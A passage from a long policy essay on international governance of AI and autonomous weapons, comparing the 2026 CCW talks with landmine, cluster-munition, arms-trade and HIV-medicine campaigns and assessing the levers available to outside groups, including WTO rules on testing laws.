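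Russia also told the September meeting that taking the subject to another forum would be "counterproductive", and Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to it. A state that opposes a treaty has good reason to praise a forum where it can block one. Supporters of a treaty also had a reason to stay, since the CCW's members include the main states that build the weapons. In August the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had called the November conference "the clearest path available" towards binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

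### Five days in Geneva

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama sponsored a proposal for an expert group to negotiate a sixth protocol over 25 days in 2027 and hand a draft to that year's annual meeting. The review conference, which opened on 16 November 2026, was to decide on the proposal.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the autonomous weapons talks, which then went ahead informally, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. Russia wanted to limit observers, a category that includes the EU and civil society groups, to one speaking slot at the end of each day, and to end that slot if any party complained that a speaker was being political. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) explains that the target was the EU, which had used its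 speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. The United States and Britain objected to the Russian conditions, so the opponents of a treaty were divided over access. Two smaller CCW meetings the week before had also ended without adopting their agendas.

The sponsors' central idea, a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, had the backing of a clear majority early in the week, now with a 2028 deadline. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows what became of it:

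| When | Wording on the table | What the supporters had lost |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Agreement on any operative part |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules, except "where appropriate" |
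| Friday night | An instrument "containing binding and non-binding elements" | The certainty of a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any statement that the result would bind |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" |

The evidence for the steps between the first and last rows of the table comes largely from Løvold and from unnamed people in a closed room. The news agencies confirm the outcome. An expert group will report back in 2028, and nobody knows whether the instrument will be binding.

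The phrase "by consensus" matters more than "elaborate" in the final text. By accepting it, supporters gave Russia and the United States a veto over the next stage as well.

Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. This reversed the Doha bargain, in that the states that wanted an agreement were the ones that could not accept failure. They had nothing else to offer that Russia wanted, and no wider package to protect them, since the CCW deals only with weapons.

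Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, complained that states had agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year". A diplomat quoted by Reuters said that a protocol was still possible and that the mandate was short. That view has some support, since Russia and the United States accepted the September elements. But the expert group spent three years producing those elements under the same rule, and they did not bring supporters any closer to a negotiation in November.

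### Leaving the forum

Løvold concludes that states that want limits will have to seek them elsewhere. Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, had already urged Norway to prepare a parallel process like those that produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. The comparison is close because both of those processes began when the CCW failed to act.

In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to come back to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign a ban. The states that accepted negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States joined the talks and asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula, but left when the others refused. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which had worked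 alongside the Canadian government throughout, shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize.

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many fail to explode on landing but can go off later if somebody picks them up. When a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) declined to negotiate on them in November 2006, Norway announced separate talks. More than 100 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

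In a fourth case, the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, supporters got around a veto differently. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty at a consensus conference in March 2013, so its sponsors took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

| Subject | How states decided | From the first invitation or mandate to an adopted text | Notable states outside |
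|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Willing states, with a two-thirds vote available | 11 months | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Cluster munitions | Willing states, with a two-thirds vote available | 18 months | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Arms trade | Consensus, then a General Assembly vote | More than six years | Russia, India; the United States signed but never ratified |
| Autonomous weapons | Consensus | No text after 13 years | Not applicable |

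Speed was the easier part of making treaties among willing states. For AI, it is more useful to ask whether such treaties change the behaviour of states that don't join.

The landmine treaty changed countries' behavior to some extent. Its parties destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, legal trade in them almost stopped, and the number of countries that produce them fell from more than 50 to about a dozen. The United States never joined, but it hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991 and in 2014 promised to follow most of the treaty's rules outside Korea. The treaty was not the only cause of this restraint, because Congress had stopped American exports in 1992, five years before the signing. American policy also changed with the president. The United States dropped its 2014 promise in 2020, renewed it in 2022, and still sent mines to Ukraine in November 2024.

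The cluster munitions ban affected at least one company in a country that had refused to join it. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making the weapons in 2016, citing falling orders and a political climate that made foreign sales hard to get approved. For frontier AI, where the companies are in states that may refuse a treaty, Textron's decision is a more encouraging example than anything governments did. The restraint did not last in US government policy, though, and from July 2023 the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions from its stocks.

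In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they said they could not give up a weapon that Russia was using on a large scale in Ukraine. Ukraine announced it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension.

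Five of the mine ban treaty's some 165 members have left, a quarter of a century after it took effect and during a war. This does not show that the treaty failed, but it does show that members facing a rival that ignores the ban are likely to leave first. Most members had never expected to need mines. Advanced AI looks much more like the Baltic case. A government that believed a hostile neighbour was gaining from unrestricted AI would face the same pressure to leave, and probably sooner, since the neighbour's advantage would grow with each model.

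Autonomous weapons fall somewhere between the two. Perhaps 100 states could write a good treaty quickly, but Russia, the United States and Israel would be outside it. Ukraine, whose war has done much to develop these weapons, might be too. By 1997 many retired generals had agreed that landmines were of limited use, but few say the same of autonomous drones.

Consensus has also protected campaigners. In 2011 the United States proposed a CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About 50 states objected that it would make newer ones acceptable again, and the proposal failed. Because a single objector can block a text, the same rule could stop a weak treaty on frontier AI if governments or companies ever proposed one to forestall a strong one.

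### Getting into the AI forums

Outsiders need access to a forum before its decision rule can help them. Civil society groups had considerable access to the weapons talks. They spoke in the expert group and followed the chair's draft as it developed, and in September 2026 the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored a ministerial forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office and the ICRC. The groups lost that access when it mattered most, in the closed meetings of the last two days in November.

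The forums on AI itself have been less open at the drafting stage:

| Forum | Who took part | What outsiders could do | What they could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2022 to 2024 | The 46 member states, the EU and 11 other states, with 68 observers from companies, universities and civil society | Speak in plenary sessions and send comments, but not join the drafting group | Drafts that the committee published at intervals |
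| Bletchley summit, 2023 | 28 countries, the EU and invited companies, researchers and civil society groups | Join round-table discussions, if invited | The declaration, once governments had agreed it |
| Paris summit, 2025 | More than 100 countries and a large number of companies and groups | Answer a public consultation and hold side events | The statement, once governments had agreed it |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | All 193 UN members, companies and civil society groups | Speak, and send in written submissions | No negotiated text existed |

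**Council of Europe.** Early in 2023 the committee moved the drafting into a group open only to states that might join the treaty. Press reports at the time said the United States had asked for this because it did not want to negotiate in front of outsiders. As a non-member, the United States had no vote in the committee, but it had influence because the others wanted its signature. This suggests that the right to outvote a great power is of little use if everyone wants that power to join.

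The observers used their remaining access to argue that the treaty should bind private companies as firmly as governments and should not exempt national security. They lost on both points. The treaty's terms on companies are loose, and it lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. The concessions were meant to bring in the United States, which signed in September 2024 but has not yet ratified.

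Who could attend the AI summits depended on the host. Just before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter that called it a missed opportunity and complained that the communities and workers most affected by AI had been left out. Even the invited groups had no hand in the declaration, because governments published it on the opening day. The Paris summit was much larger and more open, but this did not settle the disagreements between governments, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement.

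The Paris Call of November 2026 went a step further, since four civil society groups signed it. Their signatures don't show that they helped draft it. Groups that sign a weak text are also less free to criticize it, while CeSIA, which did not sign, was free to call this one weak.

**The UN Global Dialogue** was the most accessible of the forums, though it had the least to decide. The General Assembly resolution that set it up provides for the co-chairs to write a summary, so there were no clauses to negotiate. Outsiders got a hearing and a published record of their priorities, which they can quote to governments.

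These forums have generally been more open to outsiders when they had less power, and governments have good reason to keep it that way. The main exception is the EU's Code of Practice, where outsiders chaired the drafting of a text with legal weight. The EU could allow this because member states and the Parliament had already passed the AI Act by vote, so no single government or company could block the Code. The UN would find it hard to copy this approach because it has no binding duty whose details an open process could then draft.

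### What would show which rule suits AI

The case for each decision rule rests on a prediction about conduct, so conduct is what could confirm it.

A vote is worth most if the states that lose it later change what they do. The record on autonomous weapons is poor by that standard. Majorities of 156 states in 2025 and 163 in 2026 did not change the positions of Russia and the United States. The record on the Arms Trade Treaty is a little better, because China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020. Evidence that voting works for AI would be a government that opposed a resolution on testing and later required the tests.

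A treaty among willing states works if companies outside it comply, and if members stay in when a rival does not. The first condition is fairly easy to check. If a group of countries required outside testing before release, researchers could compare the models companies sold there with those they sold elsewhere and see whether both had undergone the same tests. Withholding models from the group or releasing less-tested versions elsewhere would be evidence against compliance.

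Requiring consensus is worth its drawbacks if the strong states accept a real duty and then keep it. The autonomous weapons group's report in 2028 will be a fair test. If Russia and the United States joined a binding protocol, the seven sponsors would have been right to be patient, but another extension would be hard to defend.

The answer probably differs from one AI safety provision to another, because some keep most of their value when the United States and China stay out and others keep almost none:

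| Provision | Value without the United States and China | Rule that seems to suit it | Evidence against that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | Moderate, since members could still share what they learn about models used on their territory | Willing states | Companies report no more than they did before |
| Test before release | Moderate, for models sold in member countries | Willing states, or a vote | Companies keep their best models out of those countries |
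| Admit inspectors | Low, because most of the chips and code are in the two countries | Consensus that includes both | Either country admits inspectors after others have voted for them |
| Stop training | Very low, because the leading developers could carry on | Consensus that includes both | A developer outside the group stops because of the group's rule |

These are judgements based on the weapons cases. The last two rows are the least certain because no group of states has yet tried to impose either duty on a country that refused it.

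Guterres's proposed framework could provide a more direct comparison, since governments have not settled how they would adopt it. They could vote on it in the General Assembly. If they insist on consensus, as the CCW did, the 20 countries that asked for mandatory testing in September 2026 will have to decide in advance what to do if one state objects. The seven sponsors in Geneva had no such plan, and by 3:30 on the last morning Russia had no reason to think they would walk out.

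## What could give outside groups leverage over frontier AI

The medicines campaign had leverage because a government could lawfully license a generic, a factory in India could make it, and the patent holder would lose sales. Cipla's offer in early 2001 showed what generics would cost, and companies later cut prices or granted voluntary licences when a government seemed ready to license one.

Companies believed governments' threats to issue compulsory licences because a health ministry that issued one got the same medicine for less money. The main drawback was the displeasure of richer trading partners, which the Doha Declaration reduced.

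A country without a frontier laboratory has nothing quite like this for AI. It can refuse a model, or make one harder to sell, build or insure, but its own people usually pay part of the price. Campaigners hold few of these powers themselves and have to persuade the people who do:

| Lever | Who holds it | What an AI company could lose | Main cost to whoever uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on market access | National governments, the EU | Sales in that market | Users may lose the model |
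| Public procurement | Governments, cities, universities, hospitals | Contracts and prestige | Fewer suppliers to choose from |
| Data centre permits | Local councils, grid operators, national governments | A site, or months of construction time | Investment and tax revenue |
| Chip supply | Mainly the US, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | The means to train new models | Export sales, and retaliation |
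| Liability suits | Injured people and their families | Damages, and the secrecy of internal documents | Legal fees and years of waiting |
| Consumer protection probes | Regulators | Fines, and control over product design | Staff time and political trouble |
| Insurance and investment | Insurers and shareholders | Cover, or cheap capital | Premiums or returns |
| Dissent | The company's own staff | Skilled people and reputation | Salary, shares and sometimes a career |

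### Selling and buying

Italy has no frontier laboratory, but it has used access to its market as leverage with some success. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after adding a clearer privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. These changes were cheap, which probably made OpenAI more willing to comply.

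Canada had mixed results with a 2023 law meant to make large platforms pay news publishers. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. AI companies can also withhold products from a market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model, which could handle images as well as text, in the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable.

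Procurement is a milder tool, since a buyer can usually go to a competitor. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". A ministry could also ask for independent safety tests, although few governments buy as much as the US government, and smaller ones would need to buy together. Campaigners can also start with local institutions, as students did when they pressed Yale over its HIV drug patent.

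### Data centres and chips

Local opposition can stop a data centre. In 2022 the Dutch government paused permits for the largest ones for nine months, and Meta gave up its plan for a huge site at Zeewolde. Residents' groups in several American states have also delayed or defeated projects. They have mostly won on electricity, water, noise and land, because planning law covers those subjects. A council that refused a permit over the safety of the models inside would probably lose in court, and the company could build elsewhere.

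The chip supply chain offers much stronger leverage, and some countries without a leading AI company control parts of it. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory they need. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to use this concentration. For example, chip makers could report every transfer, and cloud companies could check who their customers are and refuse developers without a licence.

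Governments have cut off chip supplies before, but for other reasons. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, largely at American request. Doing the same to American companies would be far more dangerous for a country that relies on the United States for defence. ASML's machines also contain American parts.

This leverage also weakens with use. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips. South Korean firms found other suppliers, and their government paid for local production. Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

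### Courts, regulators and insurers

Lawsuits are the only lever outsiders can use without first persuading an official. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. Character.AI, a chatbot company facing similar suits, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters that November. Public criticism and the prospect of new laws were also pushing both companies toward these changes.

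Lawsuits may become easier to win in Europe. From 9 December 2026, EU countries are due to apply a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants will have to show that a defect caused their harm, but they won't have to prove negligence. But lawsuits still need a victim, and they deter less when the possible harm exceeds everything a company owns, which is the scale of harm that frontier safety groups worry about most.

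A consumer protection agency can act before anyone sues. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive practices, so it can hold a company to its public promises about safety. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American nonprofit, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI, and by July the agency had opened an inquiry. The complaint may not have been decisive, because the agency had its own reasons for concern.

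The FTC went further in 2026. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Anthropic said the probe could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Such an investigation is a serious threat to a frontier company, but the FTC is a US agency, so campaigners elsewhere would have to work through their own regulators, as in Italy.

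In late 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A bank or hospital without that coverage might demand outside tests before buying a model. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe.

Shareholders have less influence in frontier AI than in most industries, because the founders of Alphabet and Meta control most of the votes in their companies. Many investors also want faster development.

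### Staff who leave or speak out

Employees can withhold skills that a company cannot replace quickly. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. In May 2024 OpenAI released former employees from agreements that had put their shares at risk if they criticised the company. This came after one former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign and journalists had published the terms.

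In the largest staff revolt at an AI company, in November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The episode showed how much power staff have when they act together, but it also suggests that most of them will not use it to slow their company down, especially when their shares are gaining value.

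Individuals have had more effect on public debate than on company policy. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged afterwards.

Speaking out is risky, though. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company accused the three of breaking its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. The researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

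Yoshua Bengio went further that month in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). If many employees left, the companies would slow down, but they would also lose the people most likely to object from inside. The threat of leaving will probably weaken anyway as the companies hand more of their coding and research to AI systems.

### Certifying countries

Each of these levers is weaker when one country or group pulls it alone. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a way to combine several of them. They would create an International AI Organization to certify countries, while each country regulated its own companies:

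1. The organisation sets minimum safety standards with governments, companies and outside experts.
2. Each country writes the standards into law. It might require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 computing operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation audits the country's laws and its ability to enforce them, then grants or refuses a certificate.
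4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They may also refuse to sell them chips.
5. In a stronger version, a country must adopt these trade restrictions to keep its own certificate.

The fifth step is useful because the restrictions would apply automatically, and governments would have to agree to lift them. Governments usually have to find the will to punish a rule-breaker, and each hopes that another will do it.

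Aviation, shipping and banking work in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a state that falls short. Ports can detain ships from countries that do not meet maritime standards. The Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell.

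The proposal has advantages for countries on both sides of the technology gap. The United States and China would inspect their own laboratories, so foreign officials would have fewer chances to learn technical secrets. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. Civil society representatives would sit on the board, which is more than most AI forums have offered them.

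Companies might accept a shared rule too, because they dislike following different rules in each market. Suppose testing costs a company $5 million per model and it releases four models a year. If 30 countries each insisted on their own tests, the company would pay 30 × 4 × $5 million, or $600 million a year. If all 30 accepted the same test, it would pay $20 million a year.

The scheme would be hard to start. If the United States stayed out, members would have to ban American models and the goods made with them, which by now would include much ordinary software. The stronger version is also fragile, because if a large market left, others might follow. Scholefield and colleagues think that a similar agreement would put strong pressure on other countries if the United States and China both adopted it, but those are the two countries that campaigners most need to influence.

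No group of countries has tried using trade penalties to enforce rules on AI. The best general evidence for this approach is a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties mostly fail to achieve their aims, but that those linked to trade or finance do better. Finke expects great powers to comply with an AI pact mainly to protect their reputations, so trade penalties would add a material reason to comply.

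### A testing law under WTO rules

Suppose a mid-sized economy with no frontier laboratory acts alone. It bans the sale of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations until an independent laboratory has tested whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The United States complains to the WTO. A panel would take the law through roughly these steps:

1. **Goods or services?** The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers goods, such as a robot with a model inside. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is the more natural fit for a model that people use over the internet. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, treats it as an open question whether AI fits the TBT rules at all, but governments already report AI laws to the WTO's TBT Committee. Locks (2023) records that the EU did so with its draft AI Act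 in 2021. A careful government would do the same, invite comments and leave about six months before the law applied.
2. **Equal treatment.** Under Article 2.1 of the TBT agreement, part of the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, imports must receive "treatment no less favourable" than similar domestic products. The law would affect only foreign companies because the country has no frontier developers of its own. That alone need not break the rule, but the threshold has to follow the risk. In 2012 the United States lost a case over flavoured cigarettes because it had banned cloves, mostly from Indonesia, and spared menthol, mostly made at home.
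3. **A legitimate aim.** Article 2.2 lists national security and human health or safety among the acceptable aims, so this step is easy.
4. **Necessity.** The law must not be "more trade-restrictive than necessary". The panel would weigh how much the tests reduce the risk, how far they restrict trade and how serious the risk is. The United States would have to name a milder measure that works as well, such as accepting tests done in America.
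5. **The services rules.** GATS restricts a government mainly in sectors that it has promised to open. Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, explains that if the country has made such a promise, keeping a model off the market could count as a forbidden limit on the number of suppliers.
6. **The general exceptions.** Under Article XIV of the WTO's services agreement, a government may still take measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", or to maintain public order. It now has to prove necessity itself. It must also avoid arbitrary discrimination and disguised protection. Article XX of the main agreement on goods has a similar list.

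The fourth step is the hardest, because a panel could ask how much a test contributes when the science is so young. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute, which has said that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. They also describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot do a dangerous task in a good test is probably safe in that respect, while one that can is not necessarily dangerous. So a law that quickly clears models that cannot do the task and sends the others for further review would be easier to defend than an automatic ban.

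Refusing all foreign test results would be hard to justify. The EU AI Act allows testing bodies from outside the EU to qualify if they meet its requirements and the EU has an agreement with their country, according to DATUREX's copy of *Recital 127*. The example country could accept reports from any laboratory that is independent of the developer and meets published criteria.

A good case can still fail at the last step. Antigua and Barbuda challenged an American ban on internet gambling, and in 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body agreed that the ban was necessary to protect public morals. The United States still lost, because it had not shown that it also forbade American companies to take bets on horse races online. A law requiring AI testing could fail in the same way if it exempted a promising local start-up.

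The country might also invoke national security, but legal opinion differs on how much protection that would give it. Sekine notes that the most obvious part of the services agreement's security exception requires a war or another emergency in international relations, so it would rarely cover an AI law in peacetime. Trager and colleagues read the WTO's security exceptions more broadly. Sekine's reading is closer to a 2019 panel ruling on Russia, and a government would be unwise to rely on the exception alone.

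Sekine concludes that the EU AI Act can be consistent with WTO rules, largely because of the exceptions in those rules. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) is more doubtful about the Act's outright bans and finds a potential conflict with both agreements. A testing law is milder than a ban and would probably comply with WTO rules if it treated all developers alike, accepted competent foreign tests and gave reasons for its threshold.

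A strong legal case may not decide the outcome. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so the loser of a panel ruling can often appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. The United States could also skip the WTO and threaten tariffs, as it did before its trade deal with Malaysia.

A small country can win a trade dispute and still gain little. After Antigua won its case, the United States did not open its market to Antigua's gambling companies. In 2007 arbitrators let Antigua respond by suspending American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year, but years later it had still not done so.

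### Where the comparison with medicines breaks

A compulsory licence makes a product more widely available, while most AI safety provisions restrict one. This affects who gains when a country acts alone. Let B be the worldwide benefit of a measure, s the country's share of that benefit, and C what its own people give up. The country gains only if s × B is greater than C. When Brazil made cheap HIV drugs for Brazilians, s was close to 1. If a country with 1% of the world's people helps to prevent a worldwide AI accident, s is about 0.01, so the worldwide benefit has to be more than 100 times what the country gives up.

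The politics of blocking a popular AI model also differ from those of licensing a generic medicine. A minister who issued a licence gave patients and their families something they wanted, whereas one who blocks a model takes something away from students, programmers and small businesses, and the public cannot see whom the ban may have protected from an accident.

A government could in theory use compulsory licensing, as governments have for medicines, to force a company to share its model. But this would put a dangerous capability in more hands. It would also be hard, because the most valuable parts of a model are trade secrets, which compulsory licences do not cover.

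The closest equivalent to Cipla's generic is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download and run it. Open-weight models make it easier for a government to carry out a threat to block a proprietary model, because users would have a substitute. Finke estimates that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, many of which have open weights, so users who switched would lose some quality.

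Open weights also make the ban less useful for safety. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek, as it had against OpenAI, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the company's R1 model and run it on their own machines or use it through another company's service. Banks, hospitals and cloud companies have reasons to obey a testing law, but it would hardly slow someone who wanted a model for a cyberattack.

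Military use is another gap. The EU AI Act does not cover systems sold only for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exemptions in other countries' AI rules. A company could lose civilian sales in such a country and still supply its army.

The comparison with medicines works better for information. A duty to report incidents or publish test results gives users and other governments information they want without requiring companies to hand over their models. A company would also find it awkward to leave a market because a government had asked how often its models misbehaved. If one did, campaigners would have a simple story to tell, much as they did when 39 drug companies took South Africa to court.

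## What evidence outside groups can produce

The medicines campaigners collected most of their evidence without the drug companies' help. Anyone could ask two sellers what they charged for the same pills, and after Cipla's dollar-a-day offer the price difference embarrassed the patent holders. *Access to Drugs for Treatment of Noncommunicable Diseases* reports that in 1998, relative to income per head, HIV drugs cost more in South Africa than in Sweden or the United States. From October 2001 MSF published a regular guide, *Untangling the Web of Price Reductions*, which listed each company's price for each HIV drug and which health ministries could use in negotiations.

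Death counts were also powerful, though less exact than they sounded. MSF's *39 Drug Companies vs South Africa* (2001) quotes Phil Bloomer of Oxfam saying that 5,000 sick South Africans would die during the week-long court hearing. This was an estimate, because few death certificates named AIDS. Epidemiologists tested pregnant women's blood, worked out how many people had the virus and calculated deaths from that. In 2007 UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, cut its figure for people living with HIV worldwide from 39.5 million to 33.2 million, mostly because surveys had improved. The correction did little harm to the case for treatment, because hospital wards were full either way.

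Treatment pilots provided evidence against the claim that African clinics could not manage complicated drugs. In 2001 Andrew Natsios, who ran the US government's aid agency, said that many Africans had never seen a clock and so could not take pills on time. MSF and the Treatment Action Campaign had just begun treating people with advanced AIDS in Khayelitsha, a poor township outside Cape Town. *Situating Expertise* reports that patients kept to the treatment and that the results eventually informed South Africa's national treatment plan. Of the first 287 adults, about 86% were alive after two years. The first patients started only six months before Doha, so the pilot can have had little effect on the Declaration. It mattered more to the donors and ministers who later decided whether to pay for treatment.

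### The dispute over patents in Africa

Less than four weeks before the Doha conference opened, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published the most awkward evidence the campaign had faced, a survey of drug companies about their patents on 15 HIV drugs in Africa's 53 countries. Amir Attaran of Harvard and Lee Gillespie-White of the International Intellectual Property Institute conducted it. Manufacturing Chemist's *Failing the AIDS test* dates the research to between October 2000 and March 2001.

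More than half of the HIV drugs were under patent in three African countries or fewer, according to Harvard Gazette's *Effect of patents pending* (2001). About 25 million Africans had HIV and 25,000 were getting the drugs, and treatment was just as rare where the drugs were not patented. Attaran and Gillespie-White concluded that the real obstacles were poverty, weak health services and, above all, too little foreign aid. The average African government spent $10 or less per person on health each year, while even generic treatment cost hundreds of dollars.

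Five groups, including MSF, Oxfam and the Treatment Action Campaign, replied that the survey showed the opposite. They agreed that Africa needed more aid, but MSF's *Patents do matter in Africa, according to NGOs* used the survey's own data to show that patents covered the drugs clinics most wanted. The two sides were measuring different things:

| Measure | Result | Who stressed it |
|---|---|---|
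| Patents as a share of all 795 possible pairs of drug and country | 19% to 22% | Attaran and Gillespie-White, and the drug industry |
| Countries with a patent on AZT/3TC, two drugs in one pill | 37 of 53 (70%) | Campaigners |
| Countries with a patent on nevirapine, often the third drug | 25 of 53 (47%) | Campaigners |
| Drugs under patent in South Africa | 13 of 15 (87%) | Campaigners |
| Africans with HIV who lived in countries with significant patent barriers | About half | Campaigners |

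The first row uses the 150 to 172 patents counted in two surveys, one by Attaran and Gillespie-White and one by the American drug makers' association (PhRMA), as cited in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Comment on the Attaran/Gillespie-White and PhRMA surveys of patents on Antiretroviral drugs*.

A low average can hide a serious obstacle because treatment needs three drugs at once. If each drug had a 21% chance of being under patent in a given country, independently of the others, at least one of the three would be under patent in 51% of countries (1 − 0.79³). The average also gives the Seychelles the same weight as South Africa.

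James Love of the Consumer Project on Technology added that the unpatented combinations were expensive to make and required many pills. Attaran answered that the single-pill therapies Love had in mind were not on the US government's list of highly recommended treatments, and that two of the three had not been fully tested.

The lack of correlation between patents and treatment was the weakest part of the survey's argument. Almost nobody in Africa was getting the drugs, so there was hardly any variation for patents to explain. The data show that removing patents would have achieved little in 2001 without money, but not what effect patents would have once money arrived. Attaran himself said of patents, "They could be a problem tomorrow."

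The campaigners answered that patented drugs still cost three times as much as generics, so the same aid would treat three times as many people if buyers could choose generics. Later events supported both sides, since treatment spread when donors paid for it and the donors bought mostly generics.

Much of the dispute was about motives. Treatment Action Group's *Nongovernmental Organization Access Effort Dealt Stealth Blow By Ivy League Development Institute* reports that Gillespie-White's institute received $25,000 from Merck once the manuscript was complete. The industry association called Africa a "patent desert". KFF Health News' *Patents on Antiretroviral Medicines Are Not Barriers to Access in African Countries* (2001) shows how quickly headlines dropped the caveats. The journal published letters from both sides the following February, in Boelaert, Lynen and colleagues (2002), *Do patents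 prevent access to drugs for HIV in developing countries?*. Attaran and Gillespie-White's paper did not stop the Doha Declaration, but opponents of compulsory licensing kept citing Attaran's work, as National Review (2004) did.

The campaigners could answer within days because the survey listed which drugs were patented in which countries. People who dispute a claim about frontier AI rarely have a table like that to check.

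### What outsiders know about frontier models

Outsiders can test a model once the public can use it, and some of their measurements are influential. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025 it found that this length had been doubling about every seven months, and faster in the most recent models. In its first report, the UN scientific panel estimated a doubling time of four to seven months, which matches these results, so the panel probably relied on them.

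But developers also use models that they have not released. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a risk report, published in August 2026, in which Anthropic disclosed an internal model that it did not plan to release. The company also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not been running on contractors' conversations for eleven months, a gap that no campaigner could have found from outside.

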